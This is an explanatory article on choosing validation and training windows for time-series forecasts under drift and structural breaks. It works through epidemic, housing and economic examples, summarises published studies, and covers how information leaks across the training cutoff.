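To choose between models A and B, the forecaster can run the same algorithm on A's loss minus B's loss in each week. A positive average means that B is better. Han and colleagues show that the extra loss from picking the wrong model is never larger than the error in the estimated difference, so an accurate estimate of the difference is enough even if the estimates of each model's loss are inaccurate.

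The difference between two models' errors is often easier to estimate than either error alone. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* that subtracting two losses on the same data can cancel the fluctuations and drift they share. If a turbulent period adds the same amount to the errors of models A and B, older weeks still give a good estimate of the gap between the models, despite giving a poor estimate of each model's error. A window that is far too long for estimating A's error may therefore be suitable for choosing between A and B. This advantage disappears if the change affects the models differently, as when only one of them depends on an input that has become unreliable.

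To choose among more than two candidates, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament. They pair the models, keep the winner of each pair, and repeat until one is left. Ten candidates need four rounds and nine comparisons, and each comparison can use its own window. Capponi and colleagues modify the tournament by drawing one model at random in each round and comparing all the others with it. Only the models that beat it advance to the next round, and if none do, the drawn model is selected. The expected number of comparisons still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and the guarantee is slightly stronger.

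### Results on real data

Han and colleagues tested the tournament against fixed validation windows on two real prediction tasks. One task was to estimate the share of new machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv that were about deep learning, for each of 200 weeks from March 2020 to the end of 2023. The five candidates were averages over training windows of different lengths. The researchers used 15 papers from each week for training and 5 for validation, and measured the error on the rest, usually several hundred.

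The other task was to predict sale prices over 192 months in the Dubai apartment market, which changed more abruptly. Here the ten candidates were two tree-based learners, each trained on five different windows. Lower is better in both columns of the table.

| Validation window (weeks for arXiv, months for Dubai) | arXiv topics, excess squared error × 1,000 | Dubai housing, mean squared error of log price |
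|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 (all history) | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The adaptive method was not the most accurate on either dataset. On the arXiv data, its error was about 40 percent higher than that of the 64-week window, and using all the history was also more accurate. On the Dubai data, it was 3 percent worse than the four-month window and tied with windows of one and 16 months. Its advantage is avoiding the large errors that a poorly chosen fixed window can produce. The 64-period window that was best for arXiv was about 30 percent worse than the best window in Dubai, and the four-period window that was best in Dubai had more than twice the lowest error on arXiv. A fixed window of 16 periods would have matched the adaptive method on both datasets, but nobody could have known that in advance. In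 simulations with a strongly shifting mean and little noise, the adaptive method had lower error than every fixed window.

In these experiments, Han and colleagues set $M$ to zero, which removes the allowance for extreme losses, so their theoretical guarantee does not cover the results. This setting is also unsafe for a series with one loss per week. The algorithm's noise allowance for a single observation is $M$, so with $M=0$ a window containing only the latest week would appear to have no error, and the algorithm would always choose it.

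Capponi and colleagues selected models for the following month instead of the current one, which is closer to forecasting. They predicted the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, using linear models and random forests with various training windows. The table gives $R^2$ relative to a forecast of zero return, so a negative value means the model did worse than that forecast.

| Validation window | Whole period | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 crisis |
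|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Adaptive | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |

The adaptive method came first in every column, although its lead in the two later recessions was only 0.002. The best fixed window was different in each recession. The record began in September 1987 and the 1990 recession ran from June to October, so the 32-month window left out only the oldest one to five months of the full history. This makes Capponi and colleagues' interpretation of the 1990 result, that only very recent data were useful, less convincing. From July onwards the omitted months included the October 1987 stock market crash, so the short window may have done better because it dropped one unusual episode.

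The long windows did well in the later recessions, possibly because they included data from earlier crises. Capponi and colleagues note that such data can resemble a current crisis more closely than the calm months just before it. Similarly, an epidemic forecaster at the start of winter may learn more from last winter's data than from last summer's. But a continuous window that includes last winter must also include last summer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exploit seasonal patterns.

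Both groups of researchers randomly split the observations within each week or month, so they could use the most recent period for both training and validation. They had hundreds of papers or sales per period, but a hospital forecaster has only one admissions count per week and can't split it. Dividing 50 states between training and validation would not fully solve the problem, because forecasts for states in the same wave tend to have large errors in the same weeks.

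### Correlated errors

The bounds above assume that the losses are independent. Forecast errors usually are not, because a model that underestimates a rising wave on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, gives the variance of an average of $n$ losses when the series of losses is stationary and $n$ is large:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat L)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+2\sum_{d\ge1}\rho(d)\Big),$$

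where $\rho(d)$ is the correlation between losses $d$ steps apart. If the correlation is $r$ at one step, $r^2$ at two, and so on, the bracket equals $(1+r)/(1-r)$. The average is then only as precise as an average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent losses. For 28 daily errors with $r=0.8$ this effective sample size is 3.1. (The formula is slightly pessimistic for so short a window, and the exact figure is 3.7.) Four weeks of daily scores thus carry about as much information as three or four independent ones. The relevant correlation is between the losses that enter the average, and squared errors are often less correlated than the errors themselves.

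Weekly data have the same problem. If losses in consecutive weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the 11 weeks in a 10 percent block provide less information about the average loss than four independent weeks would. To estimate the average loss with a standard error of a quarter of the standard deviation of weekly losses, the forecaster would need 16 independent losses, or 48 weeks at this correlation.

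Correlation between losses also lengthens the best window. When $r=0.8$, the noise term in the bounded-drift formula triples to $3/\sqrt{k}$, and the best length for $D=0.01$ rises from 14 periods to 28. Even at that length, the error bound is 0.84, about twice its value for independent losses.

The adaptive algorithm has no such correction, so it can treat a run of bad weeks as a lasting change. In the example with three windows, a weekly correlation of 0.8 would raise the true noise allowances from 8, 4 and 2 to about 14, 10 and 6. The gap of 18 between the longest and shortest averages would then no longer exceed the joint allowance, so the algorithm would keep all 64 weeks. Forecasters applying the method to epidemic data should therefore calculate the allowances with a variance formula that includes correlation.

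Longer horizons by themselves make forecast errors correlated. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an open-source forecasting application, notes that errors $h$ steps ahead are correlated up to $h-1$ steps apart even when the forecasts are optimal. Suppose weekly admissions change by independent, unpredictable amounts. The error in a four-week-ahead forecast is then the sum of four weekly changes, three of which are also in the next week's forecast error. Errors one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the bracket in Li's formula comes to 4, and $n$ overlapping errors measure average bias about as precisely as $n/4$ independent ones. The eight overlapping forecasts from an 11-week block are therefore equivalent to about two independent forecasts.

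Moving the whole evaluation forward in small steps adds little independent evidence. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) repeats an analysis on 400-day windows, each starting one day after the last. Neighbouring windows overlap by 399 days, so the study treats the proportion of windows with a positive result as a sign of persistence, not as independent confirmation.

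Coroneo and Iacone, in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, adapt the Diebold–Mariano test so that its false alarm rate stays correct with few held-out observations. The adapted test is less likely to find a difference between equally accurate models, but with the equivalent of three independent errors it will still miss most real differences.

### The 20 percent rule

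Forecasters often reserve the last 20 percent of a series. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of the online textbook by the statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, calls this the typical size but says it depends on the sample length and how far ahead the forecaster wants to predict. This describes common practice, but people can easily turn it into a rule. For example, *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), a summary of Hyndman's advice by the software company SAS, says that forecasters should hold out about 20 percent when there is enough history.

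Reserving a fixed percentage of the data for validation has no clear justification under drift. A 20% split reserves 21 weeks of a 104-week record but 208 weeks of a 1,040-week record. In the bounded-drift formula, the best window depends on the speed of change, not on the length of the record. For independent losses, 21 weeks is the best length when $D$ is about 0.005.

Even without drift, no single percentage is always correct. Li shows that in this case, designs that respect time order involve a trade-off. Reserving more data makes the score less noisy but leaves less for training, so the scored model is worse than the refitted model that will be deployed.

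Suppose the forecaster compares two linear regressions, a simple one with 2 coefficients and a flexible one with 12 that leaves 15 percent less of the variance unexplained when both are perfectly estimated. For normally distributed inputs, a regression with $p$ coefficients and $n$ training weeks has an expected squared error of $s^2\big(1+p/(n-p-1)\big)$, where $s^2$ is the unexplained variance. With $s^2=1$ for the simple model, the expected errors are as follows:

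| Training weeks | Weeks held out | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 83 | 21 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 52 | 52 | 1.04 | 1.11 |

Holding out half the data gives a better estimate of the flexible model's error than holding out a fifth. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimate is typically off by about 27 percent of the true value with 52 held-out weeks and 32 percent with 21, even though the 52-week estimate overstates the error by 16 percent on average. But holding out half is a mistake when choosing a model, because the flexible model is better when trained on all 104 weeks but loses the comparison when both models train on 52. Li warns that small training sets tend to favour simple models.

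### Lower limits

The textbook says the held-out data should ideally cover at least the longest horizon the forecaster needs. SAS gives the example of reserving 52 weeks to test forecasts a year ahead. This requirement is weak because a window as long as the horizon can test only one full-length forecast. Scoring $m$ forecasts of $h$ weeks each takes $m+h-1$ weeks of data if a new forecast starts every week, and $m \times h$ weeks if the forecasts don't overlap. Eight non-overlapping four-week forecasts therefore need 32 weeks.

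The window should also cover whole cycles. Daily hospital data usually have a weekly pattern, and a 10-day window that begins on a Saturday contains four weekend days, so weekends make up 40 percent of it instead of the usual 29. A window of 7 or 14 days avoids this. For sub-daily data with a short horizon, *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends test periods that cover at least a month. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) uses a test set of at least a year so that its results do not depend on the season.

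Missing part of a cycle is worse than having too few observations, because no statistical correction can recover the error in weeks the forecaster never scored. Li gives a lower bound for this problem. If two processes give identical losses in the scored weeks, but their expected losses differ by $\Delta$ in the others, any estimate of the average over the whole period will be wrong by at least $(1-\beta)\Delta/2$ for one of them, where $\beta$ is the share of weeks scored. Suppose the forecaster scores 11 weeks of a year, and the expected error in the other 41 could be either 20 or 40 admissions. Then the estimate of the annual average could be wrong by about 8 admissions or more, however precisely the forecaster measured the error in the 11 weeks.

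A full year of validation data may cover a much longer period than drift allows. In the hospital example, it would take half the record, and some of the scores might predate a new variant. Keeping the errors separate by season, rather than averaging them over the year, makes this conflict less severe. Forecasts from origins throughout the year show how the error varies with the season, while the latest weeks show whether the current error is unusual for the time of year. An annual average is appropriate only for a decision that covers a year, so a forecaster planning the next four weeks needs the error for that season under present conditions.

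### Matching the forecast horizon

A long validation window can be misleading even if conditions have not changed. Suppose the forecaster reserves 21 weeks, makes one forecast from the end of week 83, and averages the errors. The average covers horizons from 1 to 21 weeks, although the hospital needs only the first four. If the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, as it does when weekly changes are independent, the 21-week average is about twice the average over the first four weeks.

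Mixing forecast horizons can also reverse the choice of model. Suppose model A projects the latest count forward and misses by 5 admissions at one week, 10 at two, and 5 more for each further week. Model B uses the seasonal average and misses by 30 at every horizon. Over 21 weeks, A's average error is 55, so B appears more accurate. Over the four weeks that matter to the hospital, A's average error is only 12.5, so the hospital should use A.

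*Greykite* therefore recommends making each test period as long as the forecast horizon and using additional origins to get more evidence. Moving the origin forward one week at a time through the 21-week block gives 18 complete four-week forecasts. The forecaster can then report the error separately at each horizon, or weight the horizons by their importance to the hospital.

Every horizon should be scored from the same forecast origins. The block has room for 21 one-week forecasts but only 18 four-week forecasts, and if the extra three fall in a difficult period, one-week forecasts will look worse relative to four-week forecasts than they really are. The study of Google searches and COVID-19 avoids this by using only origins from which it can score every horizon up to 14 days. Each 400-day window contains 373 of these origins, and the study trains on the first 223 and scores on the last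 150.

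## How far back to train, and whether to refit before forecasting

Old training data reduce noise but may describe conditions that no longer hold, the same trade-off as in validation. An expanding training window uses everything from the first week to the training cutoff. A rolling window has a fixed length, such as 52 weeks, and drops its oldest week whenever a new one arrives. Down-weighting keeps all the data but makes older weeks count for less, for example by multiplying a week's weight by 0.9 for each week of age.

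Rolling windows and exponential weights of this kind often perform alike. When a forecaster estimates an average, weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per week give the same variance and the same average data age as a rolling window of $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ weeks, which is 19 weeks for $\lambda=0.9$. The two methods therefore have the same expected squared error under steady drift, but they differ after a break. Five weeks after a sudden change, the exponential weights put 41 percent of the weight on the new conditions, compared with 26 percent for the 19-week window. After 19 weeks, the window contains only new data, while the exponential weights still put 14 percent of the weight on the old conditions.

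For steady drift, the best rolling window follows from a short calculation. Suppose weekly admissions vary independently around an average that rises by $c$ each week, measured in standard deviations of the weekly noise. The mean of the last $b$ weeks then estimates next week's average with an expected squared error of

$$\left(\frac{c\,(b+1)}{2}\right)^2+\frac{1}{b},$$

which is smallest when $b$ is about $(2/c^2)^{1/3}$. A weekly rise of 0.02 standard deviations gives a window of 17 weeks, and a rise of 0.1 gives 6.

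### Using data from before a break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that adding some data from before a sudden change can reduce the forecast error, compared with training only on data from after it. The older data bias the estimate, but they also make it less noisy.

Suppose a reporting rule changed 20 weeks ago and shifted average admissions by $d$ standard deviations of the weekly noise. If that standard deviation is 10 admissions, $d=0.5$ means a shift of 5. The forecaster estimates the current average from the 20 new weeks plus the $m$ weeks just before the change, all with equal weight. The expected squared error is

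$$\left(\frac{md}{m+20}\right)^2+\frac{1}{m+20}.$$

| Shift $d$ | Old weeks $m$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.036 |

Comparing the formula with the error at $m=0$ shows that $m$ old weeks help whenever

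$$d^2<\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{m}.$$

For $d=0.5$, including up to four old weeks reduces the error, and a fifth week brings it back to 0.050. For $d=0.2$, any number of old weeks is better than none. Pesaran and Timmermann's solution for the best share of old data is $1/(2\times 20\times d^2)$ here, or 10 percent of the training window for the larger shift (about 2 old weeks) and 62.5 percent for the smaller one (about 33). They also show that the best share rises if the noise increased at the break, because the older data are then more precise.

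The table leaves out the noise in next week's count, which has a variance of 1. With that noise included, the old data reduce the forecast's squared error only from 1.050 to 1.048 when $d=0.5$. The benefit grows with the number of coefficients in the model, since estimating each one adds error.

A wrong guess about the shift can increase the error by more than the old data could have reduced it. If a forecaster uses 33 old weeks because they believe $d$ is 0.2, when it is really 0.5, the error is 0.116, more than twice the error from discarding those weeks. With 80 old weeks and 20 new ones, the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.25, so it is hard to tell a shift of 0.2 from one of 0.5.

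Weighting the old data is safer than choosing how many weeks to include. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) keeps every observation in the training set but gives different weights to the periods separated by breaks. In the admissions example with 80 old weeks, the best weight for each old week relative to a new one is $1/(1+80d^2)$, about a twentieth for $d=0.5$ and a quarter for $d=0.2$. The error falls to 0.042 and 0.026 respectively, lower than with any equally weighted window. The best weight also depends on $d$, but assuming 0.2 when the true value is 0.5 gives an error of 0.076, compared with 0.116 for the window chosen under the same assumption.

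### What happens when the break is uncertain

Pesaran and Timmermann assume in their algebra that the model's inputs are unrelated to the noise at every date. That isn't true of models that use past values of the series as inputs, so they also ran simulations with such models. Each simulated series depended on its own previous value and on the previous value of a second series. The table shows mean squared forecast errors for 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Each error is divided by that of a model trained on all 100, so values below 1 are an improvement.

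| What changed | Post-break data, known date | Post-break data, estimated date | Estimated best share of old data | Window chosen by validation | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| One coefficient, from 1 to 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
| One coefficient, from 1 to 2 | 0.369 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| Noise, four times larger | 1.174 | 1.207 | 1.191 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

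When a coefficient changed, calculating the best share of old data to keep worked slightly worse than discarding the old data. The calculation needs the date and size of the break, and errors in estimating them outweighed the benefit. Discarding old data was harmful when only the noise changed, because the old observations still contained accurate information about the coefficients.

Averaging forecasts from many window lengths does not require estimating the break. The newest observations appear in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so the average gives older data less weight. This was the best feasible method for the smaller coefficient change, and it performed 3 percent worse when nothing had changed.

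The validation method was at a disadvantage here because it held out the last 25 observations, which were exactly the post-break period, and required at least 10 training observations before them. Every window it could choose included at least about ten observations from before the break. When a break is recent, the same few weeks of data are needed both to show that the old data are misleading and to measure how well a model does without them.

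### Refitting on the newest data

Suppose the hospital forecaster holds out weeks 94 to 104, the average rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and the model is a 20-week rolling mean. If the model is trained on weeks 85 to 104, it estimates the average for week 105 with an expected squared error of 0.094. If it is trained on weeks 74 to 93, the expected squared error is 0.235. When the noise in week 105 itself is included, withholding the newest data makes the forecast's expected squared error 13 percent larger.

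The usual remedy is to refit the chosen model on all the data. The blog post *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought* argues for refitting by distinguishing settings from parameters. Modelers use validation data to choose settings, such as the depth of a decision tree or the list of inputs, and training data to estimate parameters, such as regression coefficients. Once the settings are fixed, there seems little reason to estimate the parameters from only part of the data. The post also notes that practitioners disagree, with some textbooks treating the refit as a standard step and others as optional.

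The best settings for the shorter training window may not be the best for the longer one. A model trained on 93 weeks of data needs more protection against fitting noise than one trained on 104, so a penalty on large coefficients that validation picked for 93 weeks may be too strong for 104. The choice of training window can also be ambiguous, because it could mean either a length or a start date. If the best window in validation ran from week 42 to week 93, the forecaster could refit on the latest 52 weeks, starting at week 53, which makes sense if the process drifts steadily, or on everything since week 42, which makes sense if something changed that week.

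Refitting raises another difficulty for neural networks and boosted trees, which build a model in many small steps. Forecasters commonly use early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving. A refit on all the data leaves no validation data for computing that score. The forecaster can reuse the training length that worked before, but has to decide whether to measure it in steps or in full passes through the data. With 104 weeks instead of 93, the same number of passes takes about 12 percent more steps.

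The refitted model also has no score of its own, so validation will not reveal a problem that enters with the newest data, such as a backlog of old admissions that a hospital reported all at once. Rolling-origin evaluation helps if the forecaster refits at every origin, because the average score then measures the whole procedure of fitting and forecasting, but it still doesn't test the last fit. A simple check is to compare the refitted model's forecasts with those of the version that was scored. If 11 extra weeks of data change the forecast a lot, the forecaster should find out which weeks are responsible.

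### Evidence on the cost of training lag

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured how much worse models perform when recent data are kept out of training. They used eight industrial datasets with 28,000 to 424,000 rows, covering tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. The benchmark's standard split uses the last block of data before a separate test period for validation.

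To isolate the effect of training lag, Cai and Ye kept the validation and test rows fixed and moved the training rows closer to the test period. Three neural models improved by 1.62 percent on average. In a separate comparison, they kept the training and test rows fixed and changed the validation rows so that the gap between training and validation was closer in length to the gap between training and testing. The models improved by 0.59 percent, because the validation score then favoured models that held up over a similar gap.

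Their recommended split trains on the newest rows and validates on older ones. Across 11 methods, it improved test results by 2.18 percent compared with the standard split. Assigning rows to training and validation at random gave almost the same gain, 2.17 percent, but raised the standard deviation between runs by 154 percent, compared with 17 percent for the recommended split. Shuffling can inflate a validation score, but these gains are real improvements in prediction because the test period comes after all the training and validation data.

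The averages combine very different results across datasets. In the experiment on training lag, house prices and shopping offers account for nearly all of the improvement. For house prices, the three models' errors fell by 5 to 14 percent, while for temperature forecasts all three did slightly worse. House prices and shopping offers are also the datasets whose rows are most unevenly spread over time, so blocks with the same number of rows can cover very different lengths of time. The results support training on recent data where conditions are changing quickly, but 1.62 percent is not a general estimate of the benefit.

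Cai and Ye's splits all keep the validation rows out of the final fit. They remove the lag by taking those rows from elsewhere, so early stopping still works and the problems of refitting don't arise. However, a score on old rows is a poor measure of current error. An epidemic forecaster with only 104 weekly counts would also lose a large share of them to validation.

### A model that is deliberately not refitted

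Some researchers choose not to refit before forecasting. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, describe a system that forecasts with a regression on known inputs, such as calendar dates, and adds a pretrained neural network's forecast of what the regression leaves unexplained. They chose the system's settings on a validation window, then kept all its parameters fixed throughout the test period, without refitting on the validation data. The system still received new observations as inputs, but the training cutoff did not move.

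This design makes the comparison between models cleaner, because the scored model is exactly the one selected in validation and every competitor follows the same rule. It also means the models are out of date when they are tested. For sales at 100 stores of the Rossmann chain, the fitting period ended on 27 April 2014, and the test forecasts ran to 31 July 2015. The individual regressions were trained on only the first 70 percent of the fitting period, up to early December 2013, which included no Christmas sales. Christmas sales affected only the weights that combine the regressions and the training of the neural network. The scores measure how well a model works when nobody updates it for more than a year. A shop that refits every month can expect different errors, and possibly a different ranking of models.

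In the regression part, Zhang and colleagues did refit, using the early-stopping approach described above. They held out the last tenth of the regressions' training data to find the best number of steps, then retrained on all the data for that many steps.

### How much history to use for COVID-19 forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to choose a training window for its ensemble weights. Ray and colleagues tested an ensemble in which a model's weight is proportional to $\exp(-\theta r)$, where $r$ is its recent weighted interval score (WIS) relative to the baseline's and $\theta$ is re-estimated every week. With $\theta=5$, a model with a relative score of 0.8 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 1.2.

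Ray and colleagues compared training windows of 4 weeks, 8 weeks, 12 weeks and the full history. They found only slight evidence that 8 to 12 weeks was better than 4 weeks or the full history, and chose 12. A practical drawback of the 4-week window is that it contains only one set of 4-week-ahead forecasts with a known outcome, compared with nine in a 12-week window.

With this choice, the weighted ensemble forecast deaths better over the test window than an equally weighted median of all the models, but it forecast cases worse, with a mean WIS about 2,400 higher. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. The ensemble gave that model more weight just as the wave began to fade. The model kept predicting growth, so within a few weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January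 2022.

Changing the window would probably not have solved this. Ray and colleagues calculated afterward which weights would have been best each week, and found that one week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's. The Hub instead limited any single model to 30 percent of the weight from January 2022. On past data, a limit of about that size improved case forecasts considerably, mostly near peaks, and made little difference to death forecasts.

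For a single epidemic model, Parag and Donnelly proposed in 2020 that forecasters choose the window by its accumulated prediction error. Their model estimates the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, from the last $k$ days of counts. For each candidate $k$, the forecaster goes through the record day by day, predicts the next count $I_{s+1}$ from the previous $k$ days, and adds up

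$$\mathrm{APE}(k)=-\sum_s \log p\big(I_{s+1}\mid I_{s-k+1},\dots,I_s\big).$$

The chosen window is the one with the smallest total penalty in a rolling-origin evaluation of one-day-ahead forecasts. Each forecast is penalized for giving low probability to what happened.

The best window depends on the size of the epidemic as well as the speed of change. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for random counts), the relative error in the estimated reproduction number is roughly one divided by the square root of the cases in the window. Suppose the true number is falling by 1 percent a day:

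| Cases per day | Window | Error from noise | Error from delay | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 days | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| 20 | 28 days | 4% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 7 days | 27% | 4% | 27% |
| 2 | 28 days | 13% | 15% | 20% |

A week of data works better when there are 20 cases a day, but four weeks work better when there are only 2, so a fixed window can be too long at the peak of an epidemic and too short at its start. Choosing the window with the lowest accumulated error gives the length that worked best over the whole record, which may not be the best length for the current week.

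### Economic models after spring 2020

Economic forecasters had a different problem in 2020, when a few months of data were extreme enough to dominate their estimates. US unemployment rose from 4.4 percent in March to 14.8 percent in April. Ordinary regression minimizes squared errors, so a month with a shock ten times the usual size can affect the coefficients as much as 100 normal months.

Schorfheide and Song dropped the crisis months from the training data and otherwise left their model unchanged. The model was a vector autoregression, which predicts each of several economic series from the recent values of all of them. Its forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but its later forecasts were about as accurate as the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters.

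Lenza and Primiceri kept the pandemic months but gave them less weight. In their vector autoregression, the typical size of the shocks can jump in March, April and May 2020 and then gradually return towards normal. A month whose shocks are $s$ times the usual size gets $1/s^2$ of the usual weight, so a month with shocks ten times the usual size gets a hundredth of the weight. They found that dropping the months was acceptable for estimating the coefficients but not for forecasting, because it greatly understates uncertainty. If shocks are still five times their usual size at the time of the forecast, ranges based only on normal months will be about five times too narrow for the month ahead.

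The same distinction matters for epidemic forecasts that give ranges. It may be best to leave a week with a reporting failure out of the growth rate estimate, but if such failures recur, the forecast's ranges should allow for them.

### Selecting past periods or letting parameters vary

A training cutoff selects data only by age, so it cannot keep last winter's data while dropping last summer's. In *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift*, Masserano, Rangapuram and colleagues (2023) instead estimate how useful each part of the past is for training. They first train a neural network on the whole history, then retrain only its last layer on examples drawn more often from some periods than from others. They search over different sampling patterns and keep the one that gives the best forecast of the most recent block of data.

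On COVID-19 deaths, the method reduced the error from 0.103 to 0.074, measured by a score for full probability forecasts that the WIS approximates. The original network's results varied so much between runs that this difference was not statistically significant. Retraining the last layer on evenly sampled history gave 0.088, which was significantly worse than 0.074, so the choice of periods contributed to the improvement. On taxi data, the method was worse than the original network (0.286 against 0.279). Like any validation on the most recent block, the method relies on that block being a good guide to the forecast period.

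Another option is to keep the full record and let the model's parameters change over time. *Bridging the Covid-19 Data and the Epidemiological Model* (Çakmaklı and Şimşek, 2023) does this with a standard epidemic model that divides the population into susceptible, infected, recovered and dead. The standard model holds the rates of infection, recovery and death constant. Lockdowns, vaccines and new variants change these rates, so a constant rate fitted to a long record is an average over conditions that held at different times. The modified model adjusts each rate daily based on the difference between the predicted and observed counts.

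A time-varying model still has something like a training window. In the simplest version, the forecaster moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation, which gives exactly the exponential weights with $\lambda=0.9$ described earlier. A fuller model can estimate the speed of adjustment from the data, separately for each parameter. An infection rate may change within days of a lockdown while the death rate changes over months, and a rolling window would use the same span of data to estimate both. But the speeds are extra quantities to estimate, and if they are too high, the model follows noise, as it would with a window that is too short.

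Çakmaklı and Şimşek tested their model on US data as they stood at each forecast date. Up to two weeks ahead, it predicted cases and deaths better than the competing models they fitted, but results were mixed from two weeks to a month ahead. One week ahead, it also beat more than half of the Forecast Hub models in their comparison, but this advantage shrank at longer horizons. A good estimate of today's infection rate helps less with a forecast four weeks ahead, because the rate may change again by then.

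## How information crosses the cutoff

Information from after the training cutoff can still get into a model. A forecaster can end the training window at week 93 and still fit the model to an outcome from week 97, or give it an average that includes week 94. The validation score then looks better than the model's performance in real use, when the later data do not exist yet. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, defines leakage by the time of the prediction and its intended use, so the same input can be legitimate for one purpose and a leak for another. For example, an epidemiologist reconstructing last winter's wave may use everything published since, but a forecaster testing how well a model would have predicted that wave may not.

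### Training rows with outcomes after the cutoff

Many models learn a four-week forecast directly. Each training row pairs the inputs known in week $s$ with its target, the count in week $s+4$. Suppose the hospital's record has grown to 114 weeks and the forecaster holds out the last tenth, which puts the cutoff at week 102. The row from week 98 has its target in week 102 and can stay. The rows from weeks 99 to 102 have targets in weeks 103 to 106, inside the validation window. If the forecaster splits the rows by input date, these four rows go into the training data. The first validation forecast, made in week 102 for week 106, is then also a training row, and a flexible model can memorise the answer.

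With a horizon $h$ and a cutoff $c$, the forecaster should keep a row only if

$$s+h\le c.$$

Deleting the other rows removes no information that a real forecaster would have, because those outcomes are still unknown in week 102. If each horizon has its own model, the one-week model loses one row and the four-week model loses four.

The overlap is larger when the target is a total. If the hospital predicts total admissions over the next four weeks, the row from week 101 covers weeks 102 to 105 and the first validation row covers weeks 103 to 106, so the two rows share three of their four weeks.

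### How long a gap should be

Once the late targets are removed, a last-block split needs no further gap. The inputs for a validation forecast can include data from before the cutoff, since a forecaster in week 102 knows the counts for weeks 95 to 102. An unnecessary gap makes the test harder than the real task because the model is more out of date. For the 20-week rolling mean in the earlier refitting example, discarding four more weeks raises the expected squared error of the estimated average from 0.094 to 0.134. A gap is useful when it reproduces a real delay. If admissions data arrive two weeks late, for example, the model should train and forecast without the latest two weeks.

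Blocked cross-validation needs wider gaps because the training data resume after the held-out block. Suppose the model uses the latest eight weeks to forecast four weeks ahead. After the block, a training row is usable only if all eight of its input weeks come after the last held-out target week, which rules out $8+4-1=11$ rows. Three rows just before the block are also excluded because their targets were not yet known when the first held-out forecast was made. A 104-week record gives 93 complete rows. Holding out 26 from the middle leaves 67, and the gaps reduce that to 53 for training.

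Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much rows that straddle a boundary can distort a score. They trained a small neural network on 1,462 days of temperature records. In the leaky version, they built the rows of inputs and targets before splitting them. In the clean version, they split the days first and then built rows within each part. The table shows how much lower the error was in the leaky version when each input covered ten days.

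| Days ahead | Single 80/20 split | 70/10/20 split | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

A single split has one boundary, so only a few rows cross it. In cross-validation, most folds have a boundary at each end, and the training data include days after the fold. These figures come from one series and one type of network. The 19.3 percent figure is also imprecise, because the clean error varied between runs by about as much as the effect itself.

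Albelali and Ahmed recommend splitting the data before building any rows, with a buffer between folds where overlap is unavoidable. Splitting first is safe but stricter than necessary in a last-block split, because it stops the first validation forecasts from using inputs from before the cutoff. It also means they scored their two versions on slightly different days, so part of the measured difference may have other causes.

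### Processing the whole series at once

Forecasters usually clean and rescale a series before they fit a model, and they can easily do this before deciding where to split the data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a paper on detecting faults in machine bearings, describes the common mistake of using the entire dataset to compute the means or ranges for scaling, or the values that replace missing ones. Forecasters should compute these from the training window and apply them unchanged to later data.

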